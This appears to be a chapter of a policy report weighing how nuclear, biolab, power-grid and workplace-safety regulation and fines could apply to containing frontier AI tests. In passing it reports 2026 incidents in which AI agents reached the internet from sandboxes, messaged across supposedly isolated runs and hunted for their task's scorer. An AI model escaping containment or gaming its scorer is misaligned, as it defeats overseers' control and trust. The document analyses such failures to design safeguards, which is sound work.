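A nuclear operator needs a licence for each reactor and has to make its safety case before loading fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at every operating plant and must approve major changes in advance. It can suspend or revoke the licence, and it can fine an operator up to $372,240 per violation per day, a maximum that NRC (2026) left unchanged this year.

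Licensing of this kind suits a machine that runs for decades with few changes. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that retraining an AI model can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the problem being fixed, and can add new errors while removing old ones. When engineers repair ordinary software, by contrast, they can usually show that they have not disturbed the rest of it. After retraining a model, the operator may therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests. Under such licensing, a frontier developer that updated its model every month would spend much of the year waiting for approval.

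It might be better to license the test facility. Its network and shutdown procedure change less often than the models do, and the licence could limit how capable a model the developer may run there. The developer would need new permission only to go above that limit or to alter the facility.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have published principles, but not requirements, for using AI in nuclear plants. Their paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. It adds that testing alone cannot give much assurance, because most AI systems are too complex to test adequately.

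The regulators therefore rely on safeguards outside the AI. Conventional equipment can limit the AI's outputs to a range in which any value is safe, and independent layers of protection can back up that limit in case it fails. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that works, which may mean not using AI.

Their paper sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. The hardest cases combine high stakes with decisions made too fast for a person to check. A use that looks harmless can still do damage indirectly. In one example, an AI system advises less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often. These trips cause more reactor shutdowns, which put extra demands on the reactor's safety equipment.

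Adelard is more pessimistic about agents. It doubts that anyone could identify every sequence of actions open to a fully autonomous system, so a monitor could only react once the system had entered an unsafe state. It would probably confine such systems to work that doesn't affect safety, or to settings where physical limits contain them, such as an enclosed space for a robot. Running a hacking test in a disconnected sandbox applies the same idea. In both cases, tight limits remove some of the benefit of using AI.

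A licence also doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found critical problems had persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance, because people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". OpenAI staff saw in May that agents were reaching the internet, but a licence would have helped only if an inspector had also heard about it.

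### Biological laboratories: containment chosen in advance

Biologists choose containment based on how dangerous a microbe is, before they open the sample. At biosafety level 1, people work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 requires controlled airflow and restricted entry, and is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. At level 4, which covers Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets.

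The American manual that defines biosafety levels is advisory, but a laboratory must register with the federal government to hold the most dangerous germs and toxins. The government inspects the premises and vets the staff. An organisation that breaks the rules can receive a civil fine of up to $500,000, before adjustment for inflation, and can lose its registration, which means it must stop working with these germs and toxins.

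Anthropic loosely modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its 2023 safety policy on biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous biological agents. Grading is attractive for AI because it would be wasteful to isolate a weak model as strictly as one that can break into companies' computer systems.

Laboratory containment rules are harder to apply to AI because a developer has to choose the containment for a new model before testing shows what it can do, whereas a biologist usually knows which microbe is in the tube. Laboratories face a similar problem with unidentified samples, so they start with stricter precautions. A developer could likewise test each new frontier model under the strictest level first and relax the precautions once it had results. That would delay testing, but much less than waiting for a theory of what models can do.

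Staff can also be wrong about what they are handling. In 2014, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention moved anthrax from a high-containment laboratory to less protected ones, believing they had killed it. They may have exposed dozens of colleagues, though none fell ill. Anthropic's test machines were online because of a similar misunderstanding. Stricter rules for live anthrax or connected machines would not have prevented either mistake, because the staff did not think those rules applied. It would have been better to check whether the anthrax was dead by trying to grow it, and whether the machines were offline by trying to load a web page.

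### The electricity grid: security rules with daily fines

The North American power grid is the closest precedent for AI containment because its rules cover intruders as well as accidents. Its reliability standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Two years later, Congress authorized enforceable standards. The grid's security rules, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards, date from 2008.

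NERC is a non-profit body that writes the standards with the industry's help. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they become binding and can order NERC to fill a gap, as FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains. Either body can enforce them. A similar system for AI might let developers go on drafting shared standards, as the signatories of the White House Accord plan to, but give a government agency the power to reject a weak draft.

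According to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), the rules require utilities to identify and classify their critical systems, train staff, protect physical and electronic boundaries, report incidents and plan for recovery. Stricter requirements apply to systems whose failure would do the most damage to the grid.

This classification can understate combined risks. In an order effective from 26 May, FERC (2026) approved a new standard for low-impact facilities, partly because a coordinated attack on many of them could do much more damage than an attack on one. A law that scaled controls to each agent's permissions would likewise understate the damage that a group of agents could do together.

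### Monitoring inside the perimeter

For years the CIP standards concentrated on keeping intruders outside a utility's electronic perimeter. FERC concluded that someone who had got past the perimeter, or a supplier with legitimate access, could move between machines and gain further privileges unnoticed. In January 2023 it ordered NERC to require monitoring inside the perimeter, and in 2025 it approved the resulting standard, CIP-015-1.

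The standard requires a utility to monitor its internal networks for anomalous activity and evaluate any it detects, to keep the data on each anomaly, and to protect that data from unauthorised deletion or change. OpenAI needed something similar, because its agents exchanged messages for weeks inside an environment that was supposed to keep them apart.

FERC also told NERC to extend the monitoring to certain systems outside the perimeter, including those that control or monitor access to it. An attacker who takes over one of these systems can enter the network using traffic that appears trusted. The theft of credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool suggests that a rule for AI should also cover the monitoring systems.

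FERC wanted utilities to first record their normal traffic. This works for a control centre, whose machines exchange much the same messages every day, but hardly works for a hacking test, where nearly everything the agent does is unusual. A developer would instead have to define what is forbidden. This is fairly easy in a well-isolated test, because any traffic between separate runs is a sign of trouble.

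The grid's timetable would not suit AI. NERC and FERC took about two and a half years to turn the order into an approved standard. According to Inside Privacy's *FERC finalizes new internal network security monitoring requirements for bulk electric systems*, the standard takes effect roughly three years after approval, and many firms then have another two years to comply. A gap that FERC identified in 2023 may therefore stay open in places until about 2030, and frontier developers will have replaced their models many times by then.

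### A $10 million settlement without a blackout

The maximum fine for breaking a grid reliability standard is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the federal penalty table in CustomsMobile's *Civil penalties, as adjusted (Rule 1602)*. The federal AI kill switch bill has a similar maximum of $2 million a day for ordinary violations.

The fines utilities actually pay are much lower. Sobczak (2019), in *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*, reports a $10 million settlement covering 127 violations, most of them between 2015 and 2018. That is about $79,000 per violation, although many had lasted a long time and the law already allowed more than $1 million a day for each. It was still the largest public penalty under the CIP standards. The previous record was $2.7 million, which Pacific Gas and Electric paid after leaving sensitive data accessible online.

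None of the 127 violations is known to have caused a blackout. In one, a manager dismissed an employee without telling the IT desk, and the employee kept access to a sensitive system for three days. In another, a security specialist unplugged a network cable from a critical device and connected it to an unvetted laptop. NERC could act even though nobody had suffered a loss, and it concluded that the lapses "collectively posed a serious risk" to the grid. The company also agreed to overhaul its compliance programme.

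The utility had reported most of the violations itself, and audits found more than a dozen others. AI regulators would probably also depend on developers' own reports, especially at first. Audits would still matter, because companies have less reason to report violations that nobody else is likely to find.

NERC did not name the utility, for security reasons. *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) reported that industry sources had identified it as Duke Energy. Some of the faults were still unfixed, so naming the company might have helped an attacker, but withholding the name also spared it much of the embarrassment that makes a fine effective. A regulator that fined an AI developer for a flaw in its sandbox could withhold the developer's name until the flaw was fixed, and then publish it.

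### Documents or security?

The most common complaint about NERC CIP is that utilities spend too much effort proving compliance. Alrich (2017), an industry consultant, collected estimates of how much CIP spending goes on "compliance paperwork". They centred on about half of a total well into the billions of dollars. Energy Central's *Why do we need to replace NERC CIP-010 R1?* reports that just two requirements accounted for half of one utility's compliance documents, one on recording how each device is set up and the other on security updates.

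These estimates come from people who have to produce the paperwork, some of which is useful. An engineer needs a record of how a device was set up to spot an unauthorised change to it. But the burden could be worse for AI. Energy Central notes that a cloud provider may have to supply this evidence for every device, including virtual ones, which would be very difficult. Developers test AI on large numbers of temporary virtual machines, so an AI rule should require evidence about the template used to create them.

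Letting companies choose their own methods may not reduce the paperwork. FERC (2026) describes the CIP standards as results-based and says they specify no technology. A utility still has to convince an auditor, usually in writing, that its chosen method meets the standard.

A more serious criticism is that an auditor may learn little about security from the documents. Abshier, a security consultant, complained in 2010 that auditors reviewed documents but did not have to verify how devices were configured, so a utility could comply fully and still be very vulnerable. NERC has since rewritten the standards. An AI law could avoid the problem from the start by having inspectors test the controls directly.

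Some utilities also changed their equipment to avoid the rules. Interviewees in Control Global, a trade magazine, describe companies replacing network links with older serial cables because the standards did not cover equipment connected that way. "Every entity I know plays the game that way," one of them said. Others compared the cost of complying with the likely fine.

Avoidance of this kind isn't always bad. If a containment rule applied only to test machines with an outside connection, a developer that disconnected its machines to escape the rule would have done what the drafters wanted. But the developer might instead switch to a type of connection the drafters had forgotten, so an AI rule should cover any type of link that can carry data.

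It is still unclear how much the CIP standards have improved security. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, asks whether any data support the assumption that they have. Ladendorff (2014), who collected the opinions of the industry's security professionals, warns that a compliant utility might not withstand an attack. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, however, argues that compulsory audits impose a discipline that voluntary standards do not. In a study described in Texas A&M's *Interviews reveal insights into 15 years of NERC CIP cybersecurity standards* (2025), experts pointed to both successful practices and rules that need to adapt.

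Sobczak noted in 2019 that hackers were not known to have caused a power cut in the United States, although they had done so in Ukraine. The standards may be part of the reason, but there is no identical grid without them for comparison. The American grid does show that a regulator can run a system of fines for security violations for years without waiting for a disaster.

### What carries over

The table sets out the five models side by side.

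| Industry | What the rule demands | Who checks | Sanction | What carries over to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Independent barriers and a separate shutdown system | The company's own audits; OSHA | Fines of about $16,550, or ten times that if wilful | A stop command beyond the agents' reach | Failure rates for each barrier |
| Aviation software | More rigour for software whose failure would be worse | Aviation authorities, partly through the maker's own staff | No certificate, or grounding | Strict tests of the ordinary software around the model | Tracing the model's behaviour to its code |
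| Nuclear power | A licence before operation | Resident inspectors | Up to $372,240 per violation per day; loss of licence | Licensing the test facility; outside limits on the AI | A new licence for every change of model |
| Biological laboratories | Containment matched to the germ | Federal inspectors, for the most dangerous germs | Up to $500,000 before inflation; loss of registration | Starting with strict containment | Knowing the danger before testing |
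| Electricity grid | Security controls, including monitoring inside networks | NERC and FERC | Up to $1,584,648 per violation per day | Fines without harm; protection of the monitors and their records | A baseline of normal traffic; a timetable of five years or more |

Researchers often compare AI with other industries, especially nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature concerns the atomic bomb, great-power rivalry and international treaties, which have little to do with isolating a test. A newer group of works covers domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds it "quite optimistic" about building on proven methods.

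Even this group mostly recommends adapting the methods rather than copying them. One proposal would let private auditors check a developer's management and security but keep public officials involved in testing dangerous models. Another would have developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. OpenAI's responders might have treated the June alarm differently if such a list had included an agent reaching the internet.

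Hatz argues that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The analogy's popularity is therefore weak evidence that nuclear rules would work for AI. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it cannot show how many researchers think the comparison is a waste of time.

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that the older rules would transfer. An AI agent, unlike chlorine or uranium, can study its safeguards and change its approach. The power grid does face adaptive attackers, but they usually start outside the network, while an agent under test starts inside with developer-issued credentials. A sandbox's certificate may also no longer be valid in practice once a more capable model arrives, even if the equipment is unchanged.

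AI also has very little history of failures to learn from. Cox reports that airlines had 0.80 accidents per million flights in 2023, a rate that is reliable because there are tens of millions of flights a year. The public record of AI escapes consists mainly of a few incidents from 2026, too few to show which safeguards prevent the most harm. Requiring developers to report escapes and near misses would add to that record, but too late for rules written now.

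Staffing may be the most immediate problem. A resident nuclear inspector can learn one plant over several years, but an AI inspector would have to keep up with a product that changes monthly. Regulators would also have to hire inspectors on public salaries while developers compete for the same people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and New York plans to fund its AI office in a similar way. Such fees help pay for inspectors but don't increase the number of qualified people.

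These objections are much weaker against isolation, least privilege, independent shutdown and incident investigation, because these practices don't depend on knowing how a model works inside. An inspector can find an open connection, or a key that should have expired, without understanding what the model has learned. The nuclear regulators recommend outside limits on AI because they cannot calculate how often it will fail.

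Even with these practices, a more capable agent may find a flaw in a sandbox that held its predecessor, so developers need to retest the safeguards with each major model. This costs more than a yearly inspection but does not require a new theory of safety. Most of the practices that transfer badly depend on a known failure rate or on a product that stays the same for years.

Incident investigation may be the easiest practice to copy. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents but cannot fine anyone. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so a company risks less by cooperating. METR had no such powers when it investigated OpenAI's agents. An AI board with these powers could have asked why the test was still running in July, and it would have found most of the answer by questioning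 staff and reading logs and emails.

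## How large and how likely a penalty must be to change a developer's choice

An investigation can establish why a test was still running, but the developer may find it cheaper to run the next one the same way. Economists usually analyse such choices with a model that Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and resources.

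A company deciding whether to obey a safety rule can reason in the same way. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *p* the chance that a regulator catches and penalises a breach, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about its average gains and losses complies when:

*c < p × F*

Suppose isolating its tests would cost a developer $50 million, and its managers expect the regulator to catch one breach in five (both figures are invented). The penalty must then be at least $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million. That minimum rises to $1 billion if the managers put the chance of being caught at 5%, and falls to $100 million if they put it at 50%.

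Inspectors cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker therefore found that the cheapest policy for offenders who are indifferent to risk is to catch very few and fine them heavily. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. Raising the fine to $10,000 and cutting the chance to 10% leaves the expected fine at $1,000 and saves on enforcement. Rare, heavy fines work badly for AI developers because no fine can take more than a company has, and a judge would hesitate to take billions over one key that failed to expire.

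A penalty for a breach can be much smaller than the damages for an accident. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. Fining the owner $1 million for using the tank gives the same incentive as charging $10 million after a rupture, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine.

### Maximum fines and revenue

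OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That is about $75,000 a minute, so the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that the company's revenue had almost tripled in a year, so in autumn 2025 the same penalty would have equalled well over half an hour of revenue.

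At the third-quarter rate, the European maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.2 billion. For a company growing this fast, the maximum depends heavily on which year is used. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* (2026) gives revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, 3% of which is $392 million. With a 5% chance of detection, only the larger penalty would justify the $50 million precaution.

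Comparing fines with revenue can also mislead. In Becker's model, a developer weighs the expected fine against the cost of the precaution, so even a small fine can justify a cheap precaution. With a 20% chance of detection, a $1 million fine justifies spending up to $200,000. That might be enough to give each test run its own expiring credentials, but it would not cover rebuilding a network or delaying a release. SB 53's maximum fine was $10 million before legislators reduced it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At the same chance of detection, that fine would have justified spending up to $2 million.

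### What counts as one violation

Suppose a developer illegally leaves a sandbox connected for 30 days and tests two models there in 50 runs. Its maximum penalty depends heavily on whether the law treats each day, each model or each run as a separate violation.

The federal FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would allow up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would instead have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

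The last column of the table gives the chance of detection at which the maximum penalty would justify the $50 million precaution.

| Way of counting | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation in all | $1 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, one violation per model | $2 million | Impossible |
| SB 53, one violation per run | $50 million | 100% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation, by the day | $30 million | Impossible |
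| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation, by the day | $90 million | 56% |
| SB 1047, first violation, if computing cost $1 billion | $100 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover at the third-quarter rate | $1.2 billion | 4% |
| FRONTIER Act, every run counted on every day | $1.5 billion | 3% |

A court might impose far less than the maximum. The California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) makes the amount depend on the violation's severity. The record settlement over the power grid's security rules was about $79,000 per violation. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would instead set a minimum of $1 million a day for companies that break its rules on evaluating advanced AI.

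Charging a penalty for each day of a breach gives a developer a reason to end it quickly. Polinsky and Shavell call this marginal deterrence, meaning that someone who has already broken the law still has a reason to do less harm. If the penalty is charged for each run instead, a developer could owe less by combining 50 small runs into one enormous run, which would be harder to contain.

### From a penalty to less harm

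A large fine will reduce harm only if five things are true:

- The standard covers a real cause of the harm.
- Developers are able to comply with it.
- The regulator finds breaches.
- The expected penalty exceeds what a developer gains from a breach.
- The developer does not move the risk somewhere else.

A weakness in any of these reduces the effect of the others. If each of the five held independently in 80% of cases, all five would hold in only about a third. The problems can be seen in a simple sandbox rule that no machine in a hacking test may have a connection to an outside system.

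The rule addresses the cause of the escapes well, since the test environments in the 2026 cases all had some route to the internet. It would not have removed the impossible tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for the scorer, but it would have made their search much less dangerous. A rule that only required a written incident plan might be easy to follow and enforce but prevent no escapes.

Fines for breaking an impossible rule deter very little, because a careful developer is as likely to pay as a careless one. Developers could follow a rule that required them to disconnect test machines from the network, though their tests would become less realistic. They could not prove that no agent will ever escape from a connected sandbox, so a rule requiring such proof would be impossible to follow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same difficulty in a federal framework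 that OpenAI proposed in June, which would require evaluations for dangers such as loss of control before anyone has agreed how to measure them.

**Detection.** Inspectors make mistakes in both directions. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the expected penalty that actually deters is:

*p × F × (1 − share of violators cleared − share of innocents blamed)*

Suppose the regulator investigates one test in five, wrongly clears 30% of the violators it examines and wrongly blames 10% of the innocent. Those errors raise the penalty needed to make the $50 million precaution worthwhile from $250 million to about $417 million. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains that such errors are likely when a regulator judges a model by its answers, because a model that fails on one sample of questions may pass on another. A regulator can much more easily prove that a network connection was open.

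A developer that breaks a rule repeatedly is also more likely to be caught. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips precautions risks discovery at every step. If each test carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, a developer that breaks the rule in 20 tests has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. A penalty of about $78 million would then be enough to change its choice.

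New York is adding staff who could make a penalty more likely. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also launched a university centre, backed by $55 million, that will evaluate models and help review developers' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither the unit nor the centre will catch many sandboxes with open connections unless someone inspects them.

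The $50 million gain includes engineering costs but not the value of time. OpenAI earns about $109 million a day. If isolating a test delayed by two weeks a model that would have raised sales by 5%, the company would lose another $76 million in revenue. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would then need to be about $630 million. A fine large enough to deter a developer at other times may therefore be too small just before a launch.

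A developer could move the risk by giving the test to a contractor, a foreign laboratory or a small affiliate. Lawmakers have partly anticipated this. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' money when it sorts developers by size, and New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Neither would necessarily cover an independent contractor that only runs tests, so the sandbox rule should bind both whoever orders the test and whoever runs it.

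Risk can also move to customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider and the companies that build on its AI, and finds that in some situations these companies spend nothing on safety and benefit from the provider's spending. In this model, heavier fines for accidents would encourage more investment in safety. Subsidies would too, but the government would have to pay for them. A fine aimed only at the provider might make its customers no more careful.

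A compliance penalty also does little to limit the number of tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that a firm that meets a standard owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it will do too much of the activity. This hardly matters if the machines are truly disconnected, but if the regulator permits some connections, every extra test brings another chance of an escape.

### Penalties in a race

Becker's company decides alone, while a frontier developer also has to consider what its rivals will do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model pairs of developers racing for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions at every step. A careless one skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has won. When the prize is large enough, the result depends on whether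 the chance of disaster is above or below two thresholds:

*1 − 1/s* and *1 − 1/(3s)*

If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, *s* is 1.5 and the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of disaster is enough to make developers careful. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads because careless developers beat careful ones to the prize. Below 33%, developers do better on average by taking the risk, and punishing them slows innovation.

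Punishment is therefore useful in the middle range. In the model, a developer punishes a careless rival by slowing it down, but also loses speed itself. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both, careful behaviour wins throughout the middle range. Rewards that speed up careful developers can also work, without the danger of over-regulation.

That danger is probably smaller in reality than in the model, because the model counts only a disaster's harm to the developer that took the risk. It includes no outsider like Hugging Face. Counting harm to outsiders would lower the 33% threshold, making penalties worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

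A later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), describes a way to penalise developers without knowing the risk precisely. Developers face sanctions for unsafe behaviour only if they have voluntarily promised to be safe. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range and avoids over-regulation elsewhere. SB 53 similarly fines developers for breaking their own plans, but the model does not account for vague promises.

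A rule that binds every competitor also lowers the cost of caution. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Suppose $40 million of the $50 million cost of isolation is business lost to faster rivals. If all of them have to isolate their tests, the cost falls to $10 million, and the penalty needed to deter a developer from skipping isolation falls from $250 million to $50 million.

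A shared rule mainly weakens one cause of racing, the contest with rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates that contest from two other causes: developers prefer earlier rewards, and part of the danger falls on others.

Restraint also requires each developer to believe that the others are complying. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm that secretly speeds up gains an advantage until its rival notices. If the risk of disaster is low enough, no agreement to go slowly can last, however short the delay in noticing. If the risk is high enough, an agreement can last despite any delay. In between, restraint becomes harder to sustain as the delay grows. Firms can therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal work. The same evaluator could make a sandbox rule more credible by confirming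 that competitors' test machines are offline too.

### Stop orders, reputation and executives

A stop order takes time from a developer as well as money, much like the punishment in Han and colleagues' model. It therefore hurts the developer most when they are in the greatest hurry, which is when a fixed fine deters least.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the model brought in a tenth of OpenAI's sales, obeying for the full 45 days would cost about $490 million in revenue. Defying the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation lasting all 45 days. On those figures, defiance might be slightly cheaper, though the company would save some running costs by obeying. Criminal penalties would change the calculation,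 because wilful defiance could bring up to 10 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

Bad publicity can cost far more than a small fine. Suppose news of a breach cost OpenAI 1% of a year's sales, or about $400 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be $80 million, enough on its own to justify the $50 million precaution. But customers might punish a company that reports its failures more than one that hides them.

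Polinsky and Shavell argue that fining an employee instead of the company usually changes little, because the two can shift the cost between them by contract. Prison is different because a company cannot serve a sentence for its employees, and it can threaten them only with lost pay or dismissal, which may not be enough to stop serious misconduct.

Some bills would hold executives responsible for the documents they sign. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early text of the vetoed bill, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. RAISE Act 2.0 would also require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, proposing a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s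 proposed AI safety bill*.

Having to sign gives an executive a good reason to ask whether the sandbox is actually disconnected. It is less useful against honest mistakes like the one OpenAI's responders made in June, because an executive who relied on their account would not have been lying. Personal liability could make matters worse if executives preferred not to hear bad news or engineers stopped putting their doubts in writing.

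### When a report brings a fine

Companies have a similar reason not to report their own violations. If the developer facing a $250 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection discovers that it has broken the sandbox rule, reporting the breach would cost it $250 million for certain, while staying silent would cost $50 million on average. A developer that cares only about money would therefore not report the breach.

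The regulator could raise the total penalty for a concealed breach above $1.25 billion, or charge slightly less than $50 million for a breach that the developer reports promptly. The discount need not weaken deterrence, because a developer that breaks the rule still expects to pay about $50 million whether or not it reports the breach. The discount would also give the regulator information that inspectors might never have found.

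SB 53 offers no such discount. Its maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, the same as for violating a safety plan. A developer whose report would reveal that it violated its plan risks one fine if it reports the incident and two if it is caught hiding it. If the chance of being caught is 20%, hiding the incident costs at most $400,000 on average, compared with up to $1 million for reporting it.

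Neither a discount nor a penalty for concealment helps much if the developer never looks for breaches. Suppose a search of old test records has an even chance of uncovering a breach, which the developer would have to report and pay $250 million for. Searching would raise the expected fine from $25 million to $125 million. A penalty can discourage such searches, just as the fear of lawsuits can.

The discount would remove most of that cost. If the fine for reported breaches were just under $50 million, the developer's expected fine would be almost the same whether or not it searched, but it would still have to pay for the search. The law could therefore treat failure to monitor as a breach in itself. A developer could then be fined for failing an alarm drill, without proof that a real agent had escaped.

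## What penalties have done in workplaces and polluting industries

AI developers have not faced fines for poor containment long enough for anyone to know whether such fines prevent escapes. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where regulators have fined employers for decades without waiting for an accident. Employers also have to record injuries, so researchers can check whether fewer people get hurt after a fine.

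### Inspections chosen by lot

Inspectors usually go where accidents are common, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others even if inspections help. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random in dangerous industries. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The study found no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

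The US Department of Labor, in an appraisal with the same title, rates this as only moderate evidence of cause and effect. The inspecting agency selected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms were in the draw but not selected, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

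The same researchers later studied a federal lottery for safety inspections, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been drawn. The lottery covered 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, being drawn cut serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison was also imperfect, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces drawn and, within three years, visited about a quarter of those not drawn.

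The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger reduction in serious injuries of 9%, or 2.4 fewer per inspection over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from the longer period and from allowing for the workplaces that inspectors visited anyway. The smaller figure deserves some weight because it comes from the analysis the researchers committed to in advance. Even on that figure, inspections cost OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, only about $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

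### Inspections with and without fines

*A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) separates the effect of an inspector's visit from that of the fine that sometimes followed, which neither study above does. It matches inspection records to injury claims at manufacturing firms in Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005. Injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that ended in a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had little effect.

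Fines may explain only part of the difference in improvement between fined and unfined firms. Inspectors fine firms where they find hazards, and a firm with nothing to fix can't improve much after a visit. Inspectors also normally order firms to remove the hazards they find, so the comparison combines the effect of the fine with that of the repairs.

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*. According to a summary by the Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, there is strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. The possibility of a future inspection has a weaker effect.

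The newer *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 studies and finds a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. The plausible range is 3% to 43%, and results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor of the effect any particular regulator would have. The two newest studies together suggest a reduction of 11%. The review also cites several studies in which high penalties improved safety and low ones did not.

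Some of the evidence is much less encouraging. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* estimates that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries by 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. Haviland and colleagues think the effect has grown again since then. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list, and found that an inspection reduced injuries by about 20%. But the effect was small and statistically insignificant when Li and Singleton used only the data collected in 2007. They also note that most earlier studies had found little or no effect.

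The size of the company may matter too. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 workers, which suggests that fines may not work well on frontier developers. But Schubert and colleagues cite a study in which, after inspections, repeat violations became rarer at large companies and more common at small ones.

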